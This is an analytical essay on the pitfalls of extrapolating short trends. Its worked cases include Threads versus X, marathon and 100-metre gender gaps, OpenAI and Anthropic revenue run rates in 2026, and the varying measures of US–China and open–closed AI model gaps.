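In June 2025 extrapolation would have been useful. Over the previous year Threads' daily users had grown by about 128%, while X's had fallen by about 15%. The log gap was 0.14 and had been closing by 0.08 a month, so on that trend Threads would pass X within about two months. By January 2026 Threads was ahead. Unlike the trends of July 2023, this one covered a full year, and the forecast extended only a short way beyond the data.

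People who predicted in July 2023 that Threads would overtake Twitter (now X) were right about phone users, but their reasoning was poor and their timing was wrong. X remained far ahead on the web, with about 145 million visits a day in January 2026, compared with fewer than nine million for Threads. Threads' later lead in phone users did not show which service was more important for news or politics, where a small number of active users can matter a great deal.

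### Women's and men's running times

Records in running cover a much longer period than the sales data for any smartphone system. Although running is not a technology race, its records can therefore show whether more data would solve the forecasting problem.

Whipp and Ward used straight lines to forecast that women's marathon times would match men's in 1998, but this did not happen. At the end of 2025, the women's record was 2:09:56, set by Ruth Chepngetich in October 2024, and the men's was 2:00:35, set by Kelvin Kiptum in October 2023. Anti-doping authorities banned Chepngetich for three years in 2025 because of a test taken after her record run, but the record stood.

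In 1992, Whipp and Ward predicted that women would catch up with men in the marathon in six years. The gap between the men's and women's world records was then about 14 minutes. Women did continue to catch up, but 33 years later the gap had closed by only about a third, to a little over nine minutes.

Much of the early improvement in women's marathon times came from a one-time influx of new competitors. The Boston Marathon did not officially admit women until 1972, and the Olympics had no women's marathon until 1984. As more women trained and competed, the best times fell quickly. Extending a straight line through those years means assuming that the influx could continue forever.

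Tatem and colleagues had more data and made a more cautious forecast. They used Olympic 100-metre finals back to 1900 for men and 1928 for women. From the winning times they projected for 2008 and 2156, their lines were roughly

women's winning time = 10.57 − 0.0168 × (year − 2008)

men's winning time = 9.73 − 0.0110 × (year − 2008)

with times in seconds. The gap in 2008 is 0.84 seconds and closes by 0.0058 seconds a year, so the lines meet after about 145 years, shortly before the 2156 Games. If the closing rate were wrong by just 0.002 seconds a year, the crossing would move to about 2116 or 2229.

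A longer series makes the slope more precise, but only if the true relationship is a straight line. Kenneth Rice pointed out in a letter to Nature that if the same line is extended, women will finish the 100 metres in less than zero seconds by about 2636. That is impossible, so the line must bend at some point, but it could do so before 2156 or long afterwards.

Five more Olympics have taken place since the first of those projections. The table compares the lines with the first and latest winning times.

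| Games | Women, projected | Women, actual | Men, projected | Men, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 10.57 | 10.78 | 9.73 | 9.69 |
| 2024 | 10.30 | 10.72 | 9.55 | 9.79 |

In 2024 the women's champion was 0.42 seconds slower than projected and the men's champion was 0.24 seconds slower. Because both errors were in the same direction, they partly cancelled out in the gap between the two times, which was 0.93 seconds instead of the projected 0.75. The gap has narrowed from 1.08 seconds in 2004, but five finals are far too few to confirm a trend of 0.0058 seconds a year.

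The gap between the men's and women's 100-metre world records, by contrast, grew from 0.57 seconds in 1990 to 0.91 in 2009. The men's record fell from 9.92 seconds to the 9.58 that Usain Bolt ran in 2009. The women's record was still 10.49 seconds at the end of 2025, set by Florence Griffith Joyner in 1988. A forecaster who extended the trend in this gap since 1990 would never predict that the women's record would overtake the men's.

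## The commercial race between AI companies, 2025–2026

Forecasts about running records took decades to test, while Epoch AI's forecast about the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic could be checked within months. It was right about which company would overtake the other, but this happened several months earlier than forecast. A forecast made a few months later from the newest data would have been badly wrong.

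### Epoch AI's forecast

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well behind OpenAI's. Anthropic's run rate, the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year, had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. The two companies' combined run rate was about $30 billion, so OpenAI's was about $21 billion.

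Early in the year, Epoch AI gathered the revenue run rates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the press had reported since each company first reached $1 billion, and fitted an exponential curve to each company's figures. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's tenfold (8 to 12). The curves crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

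The numbers are very close to those of the invented race. The ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's was shrinking by a factor of 10/3.4, or 2.9, every year, so the log gap was closing by 1.08 a year, or 0.09 a month. Tracing the curves back from mid-August gives revenue of about $20 billion for OpenAI and $10 billion for Anthropic at the start of 2026. That is a log gap of 0.67, which takes seven and a half months to close at that rate.

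The curves fitted the past data closely, with an R² of 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic. But the intervals accounted only for noise in the data, and Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows because of competition, price changes and the limits of the market. The companies also expected a slowdown. Reports to investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold growth at most. At those rates, Anthropic would have grown from $9 billion and overtaken OpenAI, which started at $21 billion, in about mid-2027, after the end of Epoch AI's interval.

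Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed. A curve with a bend in July 2025 fit the revenue data moderately better than a single exponential did, on a criterion that penalises extra complexity. After the bend, revenue grew sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. Extending that slower growth moved the projected crossing to December 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar prediction in a December 2025 interview, which Fortune (2026) later mentioned. He thought the most likely outcome was perhaps that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's in a year's time.

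### An early crossing

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced a run rate of more than $30 billion, up from $19 billion about a month before. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by the end of February. The Information, a technology news site, judged that Anthropic had probably taken the lead even after allowing for differences in accounting. In December, Anthropic had projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, or $28 billion more cautiously, so it had achieved almost a year's expected growth in about three months. The trade blog SaaStr said that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April instead of August.

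The table compares reported run rates, in billions of dollars, with Epoch AI's two curves, assuming that they cross at $43 billion in mid-August.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI, curve | OpenAI, reported | Anthropic, curve | Anthropic, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 20 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Start of March | 25 | Over 25 | 15 | 19 |
| Early April | 28 | – | 19 | Over 30 |
| Early August | 41 | 40 | 39 | 65 |
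| End of September | 50 | 50 | 57 | 71 |
| End of October | 55 | – | 70 | 81 |
| End of November | 61 | 50 | 84 | – |

OpenAI stayed close to its curve for nine months. Most of the error in the crossing date came from Anthropic, whose run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, when tenfold yearly growth would have multiplied it by only 1.8.

OpenAI then fell behind its growth curve. Its revenue run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and roughly 20% below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

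The simple trend predicted the right leader, and its 90% interval included the actual date. The curve with a bend fit the past data better, but its predicted date was about eight months late, compared with four for the simple trend. Anthropic's slower growth turned out to be temporary. You and Bye suggest that demand jumped because AI coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Revenue data from before that release could not have shown the jump.

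Anthropic's projections remained too low even two months ahead. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that by about the start of June, the company had told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* put the actual figure at $65 billion. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to set targets it can beat, so these projections may not have been its best guesses.

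### What a run rate measures

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, multiplying its monthly subscription fees by 12, and adding the results, as Ehsan explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). For example, $5 billion in usage fees and $0.5 billion in subscriptions would give a run rate of $71 billion.

When a company is growing fast, its run rate is well above its recent revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, equivalent to $19 billion a year, but a few days after the quarter ended it announced a run rate of more than $30 billion. The two figures are compatible, because a company whose run rate rises from $9 billion to $30 billion over three months at a constant percentage rate takes in about $4.4 billion.

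A company can therefore lead on one measure and trail on the other. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter was about $5.7 billion, roughly a billion more than Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Anthropic took the lead in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

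OpenAI's method of calculating annualized revenue is less clear. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage, but OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini. Some companies annualize a whole quarter's revenue, while others annualize a single day's.

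In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its run rate is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. Anthropic also warns that the run rate can include fees from customers it later finds to be breaking its rules.

### The crossing on a common basis

The companies also differ in how they record sales through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays (gross booking), while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales (net booking). Anthropic argues that it should record the full amount because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service.

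In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees that booking revenue gross rather than net made Anthropic's run rate about $8 billion too high, according to Gizmodo. That would put the run rate at about $22 billion instead of $30 billion, still behind OpenAI's. But a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%.

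Anthropic's prospectus supports the smaller adjustment. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the filing, Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google. They kept about 16 cents of every dollar of those sales, or $351 million, which was just under 8% of Anthropic's revenue of almost $4.6 billion that year.

Restating OpenAI's revenue makes a bigger difference. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that this figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method of booking revenue gross, so investors could compare the two companies. OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion, so gross booking raised the run rate by about 40%.

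The table shows the crossing date under each adjustment, estimated from quarterly revenues. The estimates are based on the assumption that the log gap changed at a steady rate between the middle of the first quarter and the middle of the second. Revenues are in billions of dollars.

| Adjustment | OpenAI, Q1 and Q2 | Anthropic, Q1 and Q2 | Approximate crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 and 6.7 | 4.7 and 11.6 | 10 March |
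| Anthropic lowered by 10% | 5.7 and 6.7 | 4.3 and 10.4 | 23 March |
| Anthropic lowered by 27%, as Dresser's figure implies | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.5 and 8.5 | 18 April |
| OpenAI raised by 40% | 8.0 and 9.4 | 4.7 and 11.6 | 21 April |

The accounting method moves the crossing by about six weeks, but all four dates are well before August. The last date is probably too late because the 40% adjustment comes from September. By then, OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July, and businesses are probably more likely than consumers to buy through a cloud provider.

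The size of Anthropic's lead depends heavily on how revenue is counted. At the end of September, its run rate was about $71 billion. OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion if both companies' revenue is booked gross, but Anthropic led by at least $14 billion if both are booked net. Both results could be right if OpenAI's partners keep a larger share of what customers pay than Anthropic's do.

Mixing the two methods produces a false trend. OpenAI's reported run rate went from $40 billion in August to $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October, which looks like a 75% rise followed by a 29% fall. By OpenAI's own method, the run rate rose 25% between August and the end of September.

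### Repeating the last quarter's growth

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue growth was 144%. Another quarter of growth at that rate would have brought its revenue to about $28 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an increase of 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The table shows what several simple methods would have predicted from the second quarter's $11.6 billion.

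| Method | Forecast for the third quarter | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last quarter's percentage growth | $28.2 billion | +66% |
| Epoch AI's tenfold yearly growth | $20.5 billion | +21% |
| Epoch AI's sevenfold yearly growth | $18.8 billion | +11% |
| Add the same number of dollars as last quarter | $18.4 billion | +8% |
| Half the last quarter's growth, on a log scale | $18.1 billion | +7% |
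| No change | $11.6 billion | −32% |

Reducing the latest trend worked better here than repeating it in full or ignoring it, as in many forecasting competitions. The sevenfold rate, which had given the worse crossing date, was now more accurate than the tenfold rate. A single quarter is not enough to show which method is best in general.

Price cuts and discounts explain only a little of the slowdown. They reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

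The ratio between the companies' revenues also stopped changing. Anthropic's revenue was 0.8 times OpenAI's in the first quarter and 1.7 times in the second. It was still 1.7 times in the third, when OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50%, slightly faster than Anthropic's. If the ratio had roughly doubled again, it would have reached about 3.5.

In late August, You and Bye had suggested that the boom in coding agents might settle down within months, slowing growth. They compared it to the launch of ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. They presented a slowdown only as a possibility, but it was a better guide to the third quarter than the second quarter's growth rate.

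### Flat for two months, then up 14%

The slowdown soon led to a new extrapolation. In mid-October, after the press had reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, tried to work out the monthly figures:

1. A run rate of $65 billion in July means revenue of about $5.4 billion that month.
2. Subtracting this from $16.8 billion leaves $11.4 billion for August and September, or $5.7 billion a month.
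3. Monthly revenue in August and September was therefore only about 5% above July's on average.

Blodget also noted that Anthropic had not given investors a run rate for September, and took this as a sign that the figure was unimpressive. He suggested the cause might be the summer holidays, a shortage of computing capacity, or weaker demand as customers turned to cheaper Chinese models. He thought investors should lower their expectations, at least temporarily.

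In November Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan calculated that it had been about $71 billion a month earlier, so it rose 14% in the month when Blodget was writing.

Blodget was largely right about August and September. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 4.5% a month in those two months, far below the 21% a month of Epoch AI's curve. But two months were too few to show how fast it would grow next. Revenue would multiply by 1.7 in a year at the average pace of August and September, by 4.9 at October's pace, and by 2.4 at the average pace of all three months. Anthropic warned that its run rate would grow more slowly in future, possibly much more slowly.

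A forecast made at the end of September would also have been wrong about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The ratio of Anthropic's run rate to OpenAI's had fallen from about 1.6 in early August to 1.4, and extending that trend would have put OpenAI back in front around March 2027. But OpenAI's run rate then stalled, and by the end of October the ratio was back to about 1.6.

### Two market shares for ChatGPT

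Estimates of ChatGPT's share of chatbot use vary widely. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time as more consumers chose Google's Gemini. But ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of chatbot sessions in September, according to *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026).

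The 81% comes from the firm Graphite, which used Similarweb's data to estimate website visits and mobile app sessions. Repeat visits count separately, so someone who opens ChatGPT 30 times is counted 30 times. The figure covers only six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. ChatGPT had about 61 billion of their 76 billion sessions that month, and each of the others had less than 10%.

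Hale gives ChatGPT's size as more than a billion monthly active users. If the share below 50% is also a share of monthly users, the two figures can easily both be right. For example, if 100 people each use ChatGPT and one other chatbot, ChatGPT has 100 of the 200 user accounts, or 50%. If each person opens ChatGPT eight times a month and the other chatbot twice, ChatGPT has 80% of the sessions.

The trend in ChatGPT's sessions also changed abruptly, from roughly flat between July 2025 and June 2026 to rising afterward. In June 2026, a forecaster with a full year of data would have had good reason to predict little growth. Weekly users rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the two months to early November, according to the research firm Sacra.

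Usage was also a poor guide to revenue. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, although ChatGPT's sessions hardly grew for most of that time. In the autumn of 2026, the number of users rose but the run rate stalled. Claude had less than a tenth of the sessions in Graphite's comparison, yet Anthropic earned more than OpenAI because it sells heavily to businesses, which often pay for its models without using the chatbot.

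## The measured gaps between US and Chinese, and closed and open, AI models

There is no natural unit for what an AI model can do, so researchers compare models by collecting people's votes or by giving the models tests. The choice of method can determine whether a gap seems to be closing. The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, nearly disappeared in 2024 and then reopened.

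### How the open–closed gap reopened

Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale,

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes.

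The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, gives the best closed model's lead over the best open one on three dates. The last column shows a straight-line extrapolation from the first two leads.

| Date | Closed lead | Chance that people prefer the closed model | Closed lead on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 | 73% | 174 |
| August 2024 | 7 | 51% | 7 |
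| March 2026 | 49 | 57% | −205 |

The lead over open models shrank by 11 points a month for 15 months. At that rate, open models would have drawn level within another three weeks and been about 200 points ahead by March 2026. That projection was off by about 250 points, more than the entire lead in 2023. A forecaster who expected the lead to shrink by a constant percentage each month would not have predicted that open models would pull ahead, but would still have expected the two sides to be almost exactly level.

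The open models Mixtral, WizardLM and Llama 3.1 405B had narrowed the gap with closed models. The trend reversed when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in 2025. The Arena scores up to August 2024 could not have shown that a new kind of model was about to appear.

Epoch AI's capability index, which uses test results instead of votes, shows a similar reversal. Epoch AI reported that Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, also in September 2024. From January 2023 to October 2025, open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

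The four-month average for early 2026 looks like a slight widening, but the difference is well within the earlier interval, and Epoch AI also changed how it calculated the average. The 2026 figure counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. The choice of rule therefore makes a much bigger difference than the apparent change between the two periods.

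### Three measures of the US lead

In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was five Arena points behind the best US model, OpenAI's o1. By March 2026, the best US model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points. Over those 13 months, the top US score rose by 98 points and the top Chinese score by 64.

Stanford HAI nevertheless concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". That is reasonable compared with 2023, since a model with a 39-point lead wins only about 56% of votes, but the gap was wider than a year earlier.

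The report also gives the 39 points as 2.7%, a figure that newspapers have repeated. Percentages of Arena scores mean little because the scale has no natural zero. The same votes could be used to give every model a score 1,000 points lower, and the 39-point US lead would then be 8.4%.

Arena scores can also reflect how companies use the site. In a 2025 analysis described by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that companies can privately test different versions of a model. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score by about 10 points either way. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 15 points too high, which is a large error when the whole gap is 39 points.

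Epoch AI's measure of the US lead is a time lag. Epoch AI calculates it for each day as follows:

1. Take the score of the best Chinese model available that day.
2. Find the last date on which the best US model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal.
3. Count the time since that date.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

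The third measure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best US models. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty:

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

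CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

| | Arena | Epoch AI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | People's votes | Results from many tests | Tests that CAISI ran itself, including two non-public ones |
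| Unit of the gap | Points | Months | Months |
| US lead | 5 in February 2025, 39 in March 2026 | Average of 7, range of 4 to 14, in 2023–2025 | About 8 in spring 2026 |
| Main weakness | Voters' tastes and companies' choice of versions | Developers can train for public tests | Results depend on a few tests in some fields |

### One model, three lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 was behind US models ranged from two to eight months. According to CAISI, V4 was about level with US models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) noted that DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months.

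Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 was within about three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it solved 32% of the cybersecurity tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. It also trailed GPT-5.5 by 44% to 78% on a non-public programming test and by 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles.

CAISI weighted the five fields equally. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one test each, so two tests on which DeepSeek did badly made up two-fifths of the result. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks. But it had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

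The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The US government has an interest in the answer because it restricts chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check the tests that CAISI keeps private. But developers can't easily train for private tests. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on such tests, which suggests that public scores understate the gap.

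### The claims of 2026

Between May and November 2026, news reports variously described Chinese models' lag behind US models as widening, at a record low, gone, and about to grow again. The table gives the basis for each claim. The two percentages come from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm.

| Published | Claim | Measure | Models | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | The gap is widening | Trend lines on CAISI's chart | Best public models from each country | Up to April 2026 |
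| 17 July | The US lead is gone | Arena votes | Kimi K3 against Claude and GPT models | First day after Kimi K3's release |
| 23 July | The gap is at a record low of 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage | Top models, including GLM-5.2 | June |
| 15 September | China is closing the gap | Stanford HAI's report and a ranking of models | Top models, including Kimi K3 | March and July |
| 9 October | The gap is at a record low of 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage | Top models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September |
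| 27 November | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind | None given in the headline | None given in the headline | A forecast |

The claim in May came from The Decoder's reading of CAISI's chart. In its text, CAISI says only that the United States tends to lead by roughly eight months. Both can be true if progress is speeding up, because a constant lag in months then means a growing difference in points. The Decoder contrasted CAISI's chart with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which showed the gap staying about the same.

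On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding ranking, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps. For Arena's broader text ranking, the article reported only that Kimi K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had replaced as Anthropic's flagship in June.

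The Decoder reported a front-end score of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, while some US models solved close to 90%. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark (2026) quoted that statement in *Import AI 465* and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, but early government tests also found weaknesses. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5.

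The record-low gap of 6% was for June, before Kimi K3 was released, so that model played no part in it. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) attributed the fall from 9% in May to GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI, now also called Z.AI. If the gap had kept falling by three percentage points a month, China would have drawn level in August. But it was still about 3% in September, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

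Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the percentage. If the percentage is based on scores from tests with a maximum of 100%, some of the narrowing may come from both countries' models approaching that limit.

In mid-September, the Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) cited two older pieces of evidence, Kimi K3's third place in a July ranking and the Stanford HAI report. The Stanford data ended in March, when the US lead on Arena was larger than a year earlier.

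The warnings in November followed new restrictions. A US rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had also made it harder for rivals to use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* said that Chinese developers had long relied on both overseas computing power and distillation.

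Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall behind by "up to nine months". That would be only a month more than CAISI's estimate in May and well within the range that Epoch AI had found since 2023. The "couple of weeks" in the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* comes from a different measure, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that China's position had collapsed.

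### Kimi K3 on two indexes

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a July blog post by scaling01 (2026), has the best comparison of measures for a single model. It calculates Kimi K3's lag on both the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch AI's.

| | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| US models just below and above Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro |
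| Lag from those models' release dates | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag between the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| China draws level on those trends | Late 2027 | Never |

Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index estimates each test's difficulty from the results instead of using hand-chosen weights. Kimi K3 was strong at programming and weak at advanced mathematics, which probably explains part of the difference between the two indexes.

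The score on Epoch AI's index was also preliminary, with a 90% interval of about 154 to 158. Compared with the scores that Epoch AI had given US models in May, the low end of that interval corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the high end to about three. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

### Models that outsiders can't test

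All these measures compare models that outsiders can test, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it. Suppose US companies used to hold models back for one month and now hold them back for four, while Chinese companies release theirs immediately. The measured lag would shrink by three months even if neither country had gained on the other.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which its own staff had been using since 24 February. Scaling01 estimates that the model would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, higher than any public model at the time. Scaling01 also suggests that US companies were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities, although outsiders can't easily confirm this.

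The usual, backward-looking lag would not change on the day a far better US model was released, even if the model's scores were known. A forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it reflects the new model but requires a forecast.

Kimi K3's backward lag on Epoch AI's index was about five months. The forward lag to Mythos Preview was about 11 months, measured from that model's limited release to March 2027, when the trend for Chinese models would reach its estimated score. Measured from when Anthropic's staff first had the model, the forward lag would be more than 12 months. Including this one restricted model also raises Anthropic's estimated rate of improvement from 18 to 25 points a year.

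Release schedules also affect the average lag, just as they affect the gap between two US companies. Suppose a country has one AI developer, which releases a model every six months, and each new model is four months behind the leader at release. The lag then grows from four to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If the developer releases a model only once a year, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten, even though each new model is still four months behind at release. China has several strong developers with different schedules, so a delay at one of them has less effect on the average.

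### The case for a real narrowing

These problems make month-to-month changes hard to interpret, but they don't account for the larger change since 2023. On Arena, open models' share of votes against the best closed model rose from about 27% to 43%. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to as little as four. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

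The three measures are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models. But votes, public test scores and a government institute's tests have different weaknesses, and models trained to do well on one measure would not automatically do well on the others.

China's progress doesn't depend on a single company either. In April 2026, models from Moonshot and Zhipu did about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public tests, according to a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 on the early cybersecurity tests, so Chinese models were still improving in a field where they were weak.

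A forecast based on these data depends on the starting date. On Arena, the US lead had almost disappeared by February 2025 and then grew. A trend line from 2023 to 2026 would show steady narrowing, while one starting in February 2025 would show widening. The evidence for further narrowing in 2026 comes mainly from the Artificial Analysis index and Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages. Epoch AI's index and CAISI's tests support it much less.

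### The next year

Extending the recent trend gives very different dates for China drawing level, depending on the measure. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9% in May to 3% in September, and at that rate it would reach zero in November 2026. The US and Chinese trends on the Artificial Analysis index cross in late 2027, and those on Epoch AI's index never cross. These results differ too much to support any particular crossing date.

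Judging by the measured gaps, the best public Chinese models in late 2027 will probably still be several months behind the best US models on broad indexes, but will probably lead on some individual tests, as Kimi K3 did in front-end coding. A lag of four to ten months would match most of the record. A temporary Chinese lead on the Artificial Analysis index would not be very surprising, because one good release can close a gap of a month or two.

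The new restrictions are a reason to expect a longer lag. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. But Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Better designs could make up for some of the missing computing power.

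Nobody knows how much of China's recent progress came from US technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and other US sources. Two countries with the same lag today could have very different lags a year after losing access to those sources.

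One forecast from before the restrictions can be tested later. In July, scaling01 used the trend for Chinese models to forecast, with 90% confidence, that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. Epoch AI revises its scores as new test results arrive, and its figure for Claude Fable 5 rose from 160 in July to 162.5 by September. The first Chinese model to match Fable 5, which had almost the same estimated ability as Mythos Preview, would therefore be a better test of the forecast than the first to reach a fixed score of 161.

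## Making a forecast from a short trend and a base rate

In the invented race, the recent trend gives the follower about a 91% chance of leading in two years. Records of other races usually suggest a much lower chance. A forecaster can combine the two as follows:

1. Fix the measure and the horizon, for example by asking whether the follower's monthly revenue will exceed the leader's in 24 months.
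2. Choose a reference class before looking up how its races turned out.
3. Estimate the recent drift and its error.
4. Keep only as much of that drift as the data and the reference class justify.
5. Widen the forecast to allow for events that could end the trend.
6. Write down what would change the forecast, and update it as new months arrive.

### The outside view

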